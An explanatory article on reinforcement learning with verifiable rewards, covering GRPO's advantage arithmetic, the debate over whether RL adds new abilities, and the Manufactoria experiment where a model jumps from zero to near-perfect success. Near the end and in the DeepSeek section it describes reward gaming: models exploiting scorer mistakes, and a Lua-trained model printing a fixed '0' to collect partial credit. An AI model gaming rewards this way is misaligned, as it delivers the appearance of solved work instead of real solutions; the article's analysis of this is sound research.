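# Sudden Jumps in Reinforcement Learning: How Language Models Come to Solve Tasks They First Always Fail

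## Background: how language models are trained on checked answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own attempts. The model tries a problem, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rated attempts more likely. Scores usually rise gradually. On some tasks that the model always fails at first, they stay near zero for hundreds of updates and then quickly climb to almost perfect. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe one such run in *RL Grokking Recipe*, in which a model went from no solutions in 128 attempts per problem to solving nearly a whole family of programming puzzles. They call the jump "grokking", which earlier researchers had used for a different kind of delay in neural networks. The jump is odd because the training method relies on differences between good and bad attempts, and a model that always fails produces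 only bad ones.

### Rewards from a checking program

In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can score the model's attempts by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is usually 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise. For code, "correct" normally means that the program passes every test, so this is a full-pass reward. A solution that passes nine of ten tests gets 0, the same as an empty file. The reasoning that led to the answer does not affect the score.

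The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek-AI took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples, and trained it with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. It avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks, because models learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes in long training runs. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, the model's accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting accuracy of 15.6% means that the base model already produced some correct attempts for training to build on. Here, "base model" means the model before the RL run under study, whether or not earlier training had taught it to follow instructions.

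The algorithm in that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. One round goes like this:

1. Sample a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, from the current model on one problem. The DeepSeek-R1 run used 16 rollouts per problem and 32 problems per training step.
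2. Run the checker on each rollout. This gives the rewards r₁, r₂, …, one per rollout.
3. Turn each reward into an *advantage*: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. Change the weights so that the tokens (word pieces) of rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely in their context, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

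When the only reward comes at the end, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistakes made on the way to a correct answer. Two mechanisms keep the updates small. One limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update. The other is an optional penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

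### Sixteen failures teach nothing

With rewards of 0 and 1, the arithmetic is simple. If a share p of the group succeeds, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Each success then has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p)), as Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out. For a group of 16:

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
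|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

(Software that divides by 15 instead of 16 when it computes the standard deviation gets 3.75 and −0.25 in the second row.)

If only one of the 16 rollouts succeeds, GRPO weights it fifteen times as heavily as each failure. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantages are exactly 0. The problem then contributes no reward gradient, whether the failures were near misses or gibberish.

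The weights may still move in such a step, even though the failed problem itself gives the algorithm no information. A KL penalty, if the run uses one, still pulls the model towards the reference model. Other problems in the batch may also have produced successes, and because all problems share one set of weights, a change that helps with one may help with another.

Comparing rollouts within a group gives no update when all of them fail. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the group mean, so a group of failures still produces an update, which makes each failed attempt less likely. This gives the model less information than a success would, because the freed probability goes to its other possible answers, whether right or wrong.

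Mroueh also analyses an idealised version of GRPO over many rounds and proves that if the success rate on a problem starts above zero, it settles at a higher value. A more general result by Davis and Recht, cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also assumes a starting rate above zero, since no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer. Both results are sound, but how they apply to real models depends on what a success rate of zero means in practice.

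### Zero successes out of how many?

Researchers measure rare abilities with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. For one problem with success rate p, and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a benchmark, they average this over the problems. Pass@1 is plain accuracy.

| Success rate p | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | ~100% | ~100% |
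| 1% | 15% | 72% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

In the third row, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 128 samples, so an experimenter who draws that many will usually record no successes. At the usual 95% level, 128 failures out of 128 samples on a single problem rule out only success rates above about 2.3%. The column for 16 samples shows how often a GRPO group contains a success during training. At p = 0.1%, more than 98 of every 100 groups contain no success and give no reward gradient, and the remaining one or two give a strong one.

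A language model's chance of producing a correct answer is almost never exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the model's final layer, the softmax, gives every token a positive probability, and therefore every finite text too. Evaluations often discard the least likely tokens at each step, which can make some texts impossible, but this is a result of the sampling settings. A claim that a model "cannot" solve a task should therefore state how many samples were tried. A *zero-success task* is one on which the base model produced no correct attempt in a stated number of samples, and the claim is stronger when that number is larger.

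When k is large, a model can get answers right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. According to the table, a model guessing at random would count as solving 12% of the contest at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024. Passing a full set of tests for a program by guessing is much harder, so code is better for studying rare successes.

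### The older meaning of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in tables of binary operations. Their most dramatic example was division modulo 97. The network trained on half of the table, with each number shown as an abstract symbol, and had to fill in the other half. It answered the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 optimisation steps, but showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out half until 100,000 steps, and reached near-perfect accuracy there close to a million. The network had in effect memorised its examples early and found the rule much later. Generalising took longer with less training data. For another operation, near the smallest workable amount of data, removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, a standard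 technique that keeps a network's weights small, helped generalisation the most.

The RL case looks similar on a plot, with a long flat line followed by a sudden rise. But in the experiments of Power and colleagues, the line showed accuracy on *unseen* examples, and the network had already fitted its training set. In the RL runs, the line shows the *training* reward itself, and the model has memorised nothing because it has not yet produced a correct attempt. The older effect raises the question of why a network keeps changing after it scores perfectly on its training data, whereas for RL the question is where the first useful signal comes from and why its effects stay invisible for so long. Findings about the older effect, such as the benefit of weight decay, therefore do not necessarily apply to RL.

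Sun and colleagues also use the term "phase transition" to mean that the measured success rate rises steeply compared with the time before and after. The term does not imply a discontinuity of the kind that physicists study. Steep rises can also have simple causes. Performance in the DeepSeek-R1 run rose sharply after about 8,200 steps because DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length at that point, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

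### Does RL add anything to the base model?

Researchers had been arguing since early 2025, mostly with evidence from mathematics benchmarks, about whether RL can give a model a solution method that it could not carry out before in any practical number of samples. The alternative is that RL can only amplify, that is, raise the probability of correct attempts that the model already produces, however rarely. The interpretation of a jump from zero to near-perfect success depends on which view is right.

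Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current RLVR stays within what the base model can already sample. They compared the pass@k curves of base models and their RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9% at k = 128. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, instead raised the whole pass@k curve.

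Base models solve some problems at large k by lucky guessing, but luck doesn't explain most of the successes that Yue and colleagues checked. They read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. On AIME 2024, it did so for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case.

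Their other argument concerns perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Under the base model, the RL-trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more typical of the base model's own solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning paths were already present in the base model. This evidence is weaker, since it comes from 16 responses per model on each of two problems, and a per-token average is a poor guide to the chance of producing a whole solution of several thousand tokens. They limit their claim to current methods and say that longer training, better exploration and multi-turn interaction might change the answer.

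A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) made the opposing claim in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning), where they reported gains beyond what the base model could do. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, using GRPO and several additions to keep it exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference model. According to Sun and colleagues, these gains came on tasks where the base model performs poorly, specifically two-dimensional letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated problems.

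Wu and colleagues then tested the ProRL models question by question. Four of the eight people who wrote *The Invisible Leash* had also worked on ProRL, so this was hardly a hostile audit. They sampled up to 16,384 answers per question and sorted 3,404 questions by which model had solved them at least once:

| | ProRL, version 1 | ProRL, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by both models | 2,400 | 2,388 |
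| Solved only after RL | 36 | 48 |
| Solved only by the base model | 163 | 175 |
| Solved by neither | 805 | 793 |

Version 2 gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics, and lost 175. On three kinds of puzzle, version 1 kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of samples shown, so the ProRL finding holds on selected tasks. Elsewhere, it led only when the models had few tries. On a hard graph-colouring task, the RL-trained model answered 96% of questions on the first try, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a task of counting animals' legs, the RL-trained model led by 28% to 4% on one try but trailed by 30% to 40% after 1,024.

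Wu and colleagues have narrowed their claim over time. In 2025 Sun and colleagues cited them for a theoretical argument that RLVR cannot go beyond the base model's limits. In the current version of *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues rely on counts of losses and gains, and accept that training can raise a correct solution from a negligible probability to a noticeable one. They now claim only that losses outnumber gains in the models tested.

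These counts are noisy. A problem with p = 0.1% has about a 23% chance of at least one success in 256 samples, so two batches of samples from the *same* model would disagree on some questions. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and 175 to 48 is far from an even split.

### Later replies

Chen and colleagues accept that this decline occurs but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a training run draws 8 rollouts per problem and one succeeds. At the estimated success rate of 1/8, pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 1. Further updates on this problem cannot improve pass@256, but they still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and rarer solutions to other problems may disappear. In their runs on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 from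 37.3% to 37.7%, averaged over two benchmarks, and lowered pass@256 by almost five points. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256 became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved no longer were, so the total fell despite the gains. When Chen and colleagues updated only on problems where all 8 rollouts had failed, pass@256 ended above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. A falling total is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new.

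Yinuo Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues for the sceptical side with a theorem. In Liu's model, the language model picks from a fixed list of strategies, and training shifts probability towards those that work best on average. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the other strategies become less likely. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on below-average strategies, the base model must overtake the trained model at large k. Without that second condition the crossover need not happen, so the theorem is consistent with both the curves of Yue and colleagues and the exceptions to them. The proof cannot settle whether RL creates new methods, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies that all have positive probability from the start, so training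 can only amplify strategies the model already has.

Experimental results have also continued to conflict. *AuXSpec* (2026) studies a model that writes formal specifications for programs. Out of about 300 problems, the RL-trained version solved 33 that its starting model missed in 256 samples, while the starting model solved one that the RL-trained version missed. In contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

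Yue and colleagues had suggested that multi-turn training might overcome this limit, and results in that setting do look different. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that act, receive the result and act again. These RL-trained models stayed ahead of their base models as k grew, but their single steps were no better. When both models faced the same situation in a coding task, the RL-trained one chose the better step only 46.8% of the time, though this rose to 67.3% just after a mistake. The individual actions were also fairly likely under the base model, while whole successful runs were far more likely under the RL-trained model. This weakens the perplexity argument of Yue and colleagues, because a base model can assign a fairly high probability to each step of a solution and still almost never produce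 the whole solution. Whether a solution was "already there" therefore depends on whether one means its individual steps or the full sequence.

According to the survey of reward models, the current consensus is that RL sharpens what a model does where it already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That edge is hard to study with benchmarks because they mix topics and difficulty levels, some of their problems may resemble the model's earlier training data, and a gain on a few dozen scattered questions is hard to trace to any particular skill. To avoid these confounds, Sun and colleagues built their puzzles from a single family of problems in a programming language they had invented.

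## The Manufactoria experiment: from no successes to nearly all

Sun and colleagues released their study in September 2025 together with DELTA, a collection of programming problems generated from templates. Templates let an experimenter set the difficulty and keep unrelated skills out of the training data. The researchers used DELTA's Manufactoria problems to test whether RL can teach a model to solve a kind of problem that it always fails.

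### Sorting robots by their tape

*Manufactoria* is a browser game from 2010. Robots enter a factory carrying strips of coloured tape, and the player lays out machines on a grid to send each robot to the right exit based on the colours of its tape. Sun and colleagues kept the rules but replaced the grid with a small text language, so that a language model can write a factory as a program and a checker can run it on test robots.

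A tape is a string of letters: R, B, Y and G, for red, blue, yellow and green. A program is a list of named nodes, and the robot moves from node to node. Only two kinds of node do any work:

- A *puller* looks at the front of the tape. One type handles red and blue, the other yellow and green. If the front piece has one of the puller's two colours, the puller removes it and sends the robot to a node that depends on the colour. If the tape is empty or starts with a colour from the other pair, the puller removes nothing and follows a branch labelled EMPTY.
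- A *painter* adds a piece of one colour to the back of the tape and sends the robot on to a fixed next node.

A program accepts a robot by sending it to the END node. If the robot takes a branch that the program leaves out, or loops forever, the program rejects it. The language has no variables or counters, and its only memory is the tape and the robot's current node. In a blog post about the study, Sun, Cao and colleagues compare it to a "tweaked Turing machine" that can read only at the left end of the tape and write only at the right. A Turing machine is the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes on a tape.

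Here is a complete program that accepts any red-and-blue tape containing a B directly followed by an R:

```
START start:
  NEXT s0
PULLER_RB s0:
  [R] s0
  [B] s1
PULLER_RB s1:
  [R] end
  [B] s1
END end
```

When a robot has the tape RBBR, node s0 removes the R and sends the robot back to s0. It then removes the first B and sends the robot to s1, a node that stands for "the last piece was a B". The second B leaves the robot at s1, and the final R takes it to END. A robot with the tape RRB also reaches s1, but with an empty tape. Since s1 has no branch for an empty tape, the program rejects the robot.

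The last line in s1 is the easiest to get wrong. A program that rejected the robot there, because the next piece was a B instead of an R, would miss the BR in BBR. Longer strings need more care. If a program searching for BRRR has matched BRR and then reads a B, it must fall back to "one piece matched", not to the start. Every string needs its own set of fallbacks. Tapes with all four colours also need more pullers, because each puller handles only two colours.

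Sun and colleagues made 14 families of puzzles and sorted them into four tiers by the average score of four widely used models:

| Tier | Families | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | APPEND, EXACT, START | Accept if the tape starts with BR |
| Easy | ENDS, REGEX, HAS, COMPR | Accept if the tape contains RYY |
| Medium | PREPEND, MUTATE, BIT_OP | Put BR at the beginning of the tape |
| Hard | FDIV, SYMM, MINMAX, ADD | Read B as 1 and R as 0, and add 8 to the number |

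In 2025, GPT-5 was the only one of the four models with any real success on the medium tier, and none of them could solve the hard tier. The main experiment uses HAS, a family ranked as easy in the study, in which each puzzle requires a program that accepts tapes containing a given string. Since GPT-5 had some success on harder families, at least one of the four models could presumably solve some HAS puzzles from the written rules alone. The zero success rate in this experiment is that of one small model.

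### How new is the task?

If the model had seen the task during pretraining, RL might only be recovering something it had memorised. Sun and colleagues give three reasons to think it had not. Solutions to the original game exist only as images on old websites, and the text language did not exist before the study. The researchers also designed their own puzzle families and reused none of the game's levels. Finally, they argue that with two such limited node types, the puzzles require different kinds of strategies from ordinary programming or Turing-machine exercises.

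The language and the puzzles are convincingly new. The argument that the strategies are also new is weaker, at least for HAS. A program that uses only pullers is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once from left to right. Building an automaton that finds a given string is a standard textbook exercise, and Sun and colleagues liken the game's logic to constructing finite automata. The model also did not have to guess the rules, because every prompt contains a full description of the language and a short example program. For HAS, it had to learn to carry out a well-known construction without mistakes in an unfamiliar notation, which it clearly could not do before training. Families such as PREPEND require more, because a painter can write only at the back of the tape, so putting something at the front means cycling through the whole tape.

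### The model and the training set-up

The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight, instruction-tuned model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues generated 742 HAS puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before training, the model's pass@128 on HAS puzzles was 0%.

As the background section explained, 128 failures on a single problem rule out only success rates above about 2.3%. If the reported zero covers all 100 test puzzles, however, the model failed 12,800 attempts, which rules out an *average* success rate above about 0.023%. Individual puzzles could still have had a higher rate, and even an average of 0.023% could produce occasional successes when training draws hundreds of attempts per step.

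The test puzzles closely resemble the training puzzles because the generator only swaps the string in the template. The study's examples of HAS strings have three to five letters. There are 1,344 possible four-colour strings of those lengths, so if the whole family stays within that range, the 842 puzzles cover more than half of them. Success on the test set therefore shows that the model has learned to handle new strings of a familiar kind, but not that it can program in Manufactoria generally.

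Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 768 rollouts of up to about 10,000 tokens each. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ throughout, and there was no KL penalty. Without that penalty, a step in which all 768 rollouts fail barely changes the weights, since only leftover momentum in the optimiser can still move them.

With 742 puzzles and 48 per step, each puzzle comes up again about every 15 steps, which makes a jump easier to see. Sun and colleagues argue that large mixed training sets hide this kind of learning because the model rarely trains on the same hard problem again, and because averages over the whole set obscure progress on a few problems.

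### Three ways of training

Sun and colleagues first trained the model on the full-pass reward alone. The reward stayed at zero, as expected, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

They then switched to the per-test reward, which is the fraction of tests that a program passes. If one failed program passes six of ten tests and another passes four, their rewards differ, and GRPO can use that difference to update the model. The model's score rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, and the model still wrote almost no fully correct programs.

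Training succeeded when Sun and colleagues used the two rewards in sequence. They first trained the model on the per-test reward as a warm-up, then continued from that checkpoint with the full-pass reward, which had failed on the untrained model. Very little seemed to happen for about 450 steps. The full-pass rate then rose sharply, and training settled at near-perfect scores. In their pass@k comparison, the base model is at 0% and the trained model at 100%.

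The 450 steps of plateau amount to about 345,600 attempts, or some 466 for each training puzzle. How many of these succeeded is hard to say, because Sun and colleagues give two different figures for the success rate in this part of the experiment. For training on the per-test reward, they put the full-pass rate below 0.01%. For the model after warm-up, and for the 450-step plateau, they put it below 1%. The figures do not contradict each other, since any rate below 0.01% is also below 1%. But they leave a hundredfold range for the amount of signal that the full-pass reward could supply when it took over:

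| Full-pass rate | Successful attempts per step | Puzzles per step with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

(The last column assumes that all puzzles are equally hard.)

At a success rate of 1%, about seven of the 48 groups in each step contain a success and produce an update. At 0.01%, the model would go about 13 steps between successes, with fewer than eight in the 76,800 attempts of a 100-step warm-up. The test set is too small to narrow down the rate. If each of the 100 puzzles gets four attempts, the lowest possible score above zero is 0.25%, so a figure such as 0.01% could only come from counting training attempts.

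Sun and colleagues describe the plateau as exploration, the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, and the rest as convergence, in which RL reinforces what the model has found. This is an interpretation, because the curve shows only how often programs pass every test. On an axis from 0 to 100%, even a hundredfold improvement from 0.01% to 1% looks flat. The model may have found the strategy suddenly at the end of the plateau, or it may have been improving steadily in ways the plot could not show.

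Nor does the recipe work on everything. On the harder PREPEND family, the warm-up never produced any full passes.

### Trying to shorten the plateau

If successes are rare during the plateau, it makes sense to reuse them. Sun and colleagues tried this with *experience replay*. They saved every successful attempt, and when a puzzle came up again, they included up to three of its most recent successes in the new group of rollouts.

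If all 16 new attempts at a puzzle fail, the group would normally provide no training signal. Adding three saved successes brings the group to 19 attempts, and each success then gets an advantage of about 2.3 and each failure about −0.43, by the formulas in the background section. A single lucky attempt, which would otherwise affect one update, can now contribute every time its puzzle returns. Replay cannot supply the first success, so it does not replace the warm-up.

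The jump came earlier with replay, but the climb afterwards was slower than in the plain run. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because the saved attempts are *off-policy*, meaning an earlier version of the model wrote them. GRPO works best with the current model's own attempts. Once the model can solve most puzzles, old solutions may pull it back towards ways of writing programs that it has since improved on.

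They also tried telling the model what it had done wrong. Once per attempt, when the model finished, they replaced the marker that ends its answer with feedback from the checker, such as the test cases that the program had failed, and let the model continue writing. This also made the jump happen earlier, but it made training less stable, which they again attributed to text that the model had not written itself. In a common failure, the model received the feedback and then repeated its original wrong program.

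The run with feedback also used replay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. Feedback also changes the task a little, making it easier because the model sees a failed test and gets a second try.

### Other runs, and a collapse

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in other settings to check that the jump was not limited to one model or task family. Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different model family, also plateaued and then jumped on HAS. Qwen3-4B did the same on REGEX, where the program must accept tapes that match a pattern such as one or more copies of RBR followed by an optional B. They also repeated the experiment with a task about simulating bouncing balls.

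These runs show that the shape of the curve is not unique to a single set-up, but they are weaker evidence that a model can start with no successes and learn to solve a task. Qwen3-4B already had a small but non-zero success rate on REGEX before training, and it could also solve some of the bouncing-ball problems. For Nemotron-14B, Sun and colleagues do not report how often the untrained model solved HAS. Qwen3-4B on HAS is therefore the only run with both a documented success rate of zero at 128 samples and a near-perfect result after the staged recipe.

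REGEX was still useful for testing whether a warm-up helps when the model can already solve a puzzle now and then. Sun and colleagues compared a run that used the full-pass reward from the start with one that first used a per-test reward for 100 steps. Without the warm-up, the model improved slowly and sometimes got worse again. With it, the model improved faster and more steadily. This makes sense because a reward that only one attempt in hundreds earns is a noisy signal, though better than no reward. The same model on the same puzzle family can therefore show either a slow, uneven climb or a plateau followed by a jump, depending on the details of training.

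In the REGEX run with the jump, Sun and colleagues kept training after the model had converged on high scores, and performance eventually collapsed. The final score from this recipe therefore depends on when training stops. Sun and colleagues recommend stopping early or adding something to stabilise training, but they do not identify a cause. One possible cause is that GRPO gives the rare failures the most weight once almost every attempt succeeds. Another is that these runs had no KL penalty to keep the model close to a version that worked. Sun and colleagues did not test either explanation.

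### How much can one run show?

Sun and colleagues list a random seed of 1 in their settings and state that they changed only the data, the model and the type of reward between experiments, which implies that they trained each set-up once. The averages over four runs come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with a different training seed.

The reason is cost. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1,152 chip-hours. The warm-up and plateau last roughly 550 steps, so about 40 hours pass before any results appear. Running ten seeds for each of the main comparisons would have multiplied a large bill by ten.

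One run is enough to show that a jump can happen. The HAS result is also supported by four other runs that took off, one with replay, one with replay and feedback, one with Nemotron-14B, and one that used REGEX puzzles in place of the warm-up. It is unlikely that all of these were flukes. But because each run used a different setup, they cannot show how often the recipe fails or how long the plateau usually lasts.

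Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much luck can matter, using models small enough to train hundreds of times, most with about 10 million parameters. The models played text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as the key to a chest, sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. The team made this switch rare in the pretraining data and then trained the models with a version of GRPO. The model learned to switch for none of the nine puzzle rules in 138 of 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some in 19. Near the boundary between learning none and learning all, two runs with the same configuration could end differently.

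They also found a way to predict a run's odds of success. They used the base model to estimate how many groups in the whole run would contain at least one attempt that won by switching. When the estimate was about 10, one run in ten succeeded. At about 35, half did, and at about 80, nine in ten did.

If the same thresholds applied to Manufactoria, the outcome would depend heavily on the success rate after warm-up, which is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. At 1%, the run would collect 80 successful groups within about a dozen steps, and the jump would have been very likely. At 0.01%, it would need more than 450 steps to collect 35, and a different seed might well have failed. (The plateau also lasted 450 steps, which is probably a coincidence.) The thresholds almost certainly do not carry over exactly. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they shift with the learning rate, the optimiser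 and the size of the model, and their largest model had 85 million parameters, compared with 4 billion for Qwen3-4B. But the experiment still gives a concrete reason to run more seeds.

In the small models, no run learned the switch when it was rare enough, but 15 out of 20 runs did with four to eight times as much training. Qwen3-4B's average success rate on HAS could have been as high as 0.023% without producing a success in 12,800 attempts. At that rate, training would produce a success about every six steps. The run that never left zero therefore shows only that full-pass training failed for as long as Sun and colleagues continued it, not that the warm-up is strictly necessary, although a warm-up of 100 steps certainly requires less training than waiting.

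The evidence for the jump is stronger than the evidence comparing training tricks. With only one run of each kind, we don't know how much the jump's timing varies between seeds, so we can't conclude that replay brings it forward. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports a gain in a model with 1.7 billion parameters that appeared across six seeds but failed to replicate on eighteen new ones. The gains in that work were only a point or two, so this failure doesn't cast doubt on a rise from zero to near 100%, but it is a good reason not to make much of one curve rising somewhat before another. The same caution applies to the REGEX comparison with and without a warm-up.

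The plots for REGEX, the bouncing balls and Nemotron-14B show the full-pass rate on *training* problems. Each HAS puzzle comes up again about every 15 steps, so a model could in principle improve its training score by memorising a separate program for each one. A near-perfect score on unseen strings would rule this out, so the pass@k comparison on HAS, presumably on its 100 test puzzles, is important. Memorisation also wouldn't easily explain why the success rate rises on so many puzzles at about the same time.

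### Since publication

Sun and colleagues revised the study in October 2025. It also appeared in the programme of NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, under the title *DELTA*, with the same claims in its abstract. ML Anthology, an index of research papers, lists it as a publication of ICLR 2026, another major machine-learning conference.

Later researchers have mostly tried to explain the curve. In February 2026, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* cited the experiment and proved that a plateau followed by a rapid rise occurs in a mathematical model of training on a mixture of shorter and longer problems. This gives one possible mechanism, but the proof concerns an idealised learner and does not test the Manufactoria run. No independent rerun of the experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the evidence for the HAS curve still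 comes from the team that designed the puzzles.

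## Graded rewards: when partial credit leads to full solutions

A warm-up on the per-test reward enabled the HAS run to raise its success rate above zero. This reward is graded, meaning that it gives partial credit to failed attempts. Partial credit must meet two conditions to help a model that never succeeds. First, different failures on the same problem must earn different scores, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of equal scores. Second, improving the score must lead toward a full solution, in steps that are each common enough to appear among the model's attempts.

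A task with many parts shows why partial credit can help so much. If a model gets each of ten parts right half the time, it gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, but a typical attempt gets five right, and some get more than others. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) compare the strength of the average update with its random noise. They prove that if the reward requires all n parts and the model gets each right with probability p, this ratio shrinks like p^(n/2). If the reward is the fraction of parts solved, the ratio shrinks only like 1/√n, under some regularity conditions. At p = 1/2, going from 10 parts to 20 therefore shrinks the ratio by a factor of 32 with the all-or-nothing reward and 1.4 with the fractional one.

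Partial credit can also favour the wrong attempts. Suppose a score counts how many steps of a known solution an attempt reaches, and that solution has six steps, the last being the answer. A failed attempt that reaches the first five steps scores 5, while an attempt that finds the answer by a route that skips those steps scores 1. Fu and colleagues fix this by counting a step as reached once the attempt has reached every step that depends on it, so any correct answer earns full marks. They prove that if some policy always reaches the answer, the best policies under the fixed score are the same as under the all-or-nothing reward.

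The per-test reward doesn't need this repair, since a program scores 1 only if it passes every test. But a theorem about the best policy doesn't guarantee that training will reach that policy.

### Half marks for rejecting everything

The following hypothetical example uses the puzzle from the previous section, in which a program must accept tapes containing BR. Suppose the checker has ten tapes. A correct program accepts BR, RBR, BBR, BRB and RBBR, and rejects R, B, BB, RRB and the empty tape.

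| Program | Tapes handled correctly | Per-test reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the match perfectly, but accepts where it should reject and vice versa | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, except that it misses the BR in BBR | 8 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 10 | 1 |

The program with the lowest score contains the whole idea of the solution and needs changes to only three branches, while the program that rejects everything gets half marks without containing any of that idea.

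GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the differences between rewards. If 15 attempts reject everything and one has its exits the wrong way round, the advantages are 0.26 for each of the 15 and −3.87 for the other, the same as for 15 full solutions and one failure. Once all 16 attempts reject everything, they all score 0.5 and the problem contributes no gradient, just as when they all scored 0.

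A model stuck at partial credit can still improve. If one attempt in the group scores 0.8, it gets an advantage of 3.87, and training strongly reinforces it. The model stays stuck only when the next improvement is too rare to appear among its attempts. A graded reward replaces one very unlikely step with several smaller ones, and learning stalls at the first step that the model almost never makes by chance.

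The same arithmetic shows why a later switch to the full-pass reward can matter. Suppose that after a warm-up, a group contains one full solution, seven programs that pass nine tests out of ten, and eight that pass five:

| Attempts | Advantage with per-test reward | Advantage with full-pass reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 full solution | 1.42 | 3.87 |
| 7 near misses | 0.93 each | −0.26 each |
| 8 half-right programs | −0.99 each | −0.26 each |

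With the per-test reward, the seven near misses together get 4.6 times the weight of the full solution, so training mostly reinforces programs that fail. The full-pass reward puts all the positive weight on the full solution, but it is useless before the first one appears, so the order of the two stages matters. The HAS run fits this account, but its reward curves don't show which wrong programs the model wrote when the per-test reward levelled off.

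### Traps in ordinary programming problems

*Agnostics* (2025) reports training Qwen3-4B to solve contest problems in the programming language Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. The partial credit rose faster than the full credit. Many of the model's answers offered a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On held-out problems, the model produced full solutions far less often than a sister model from the same project. The reward distinguished between failures by scoring a crash lower than a program that ran, but it gave no additional credit for progress between printing "0" and solving the problem.

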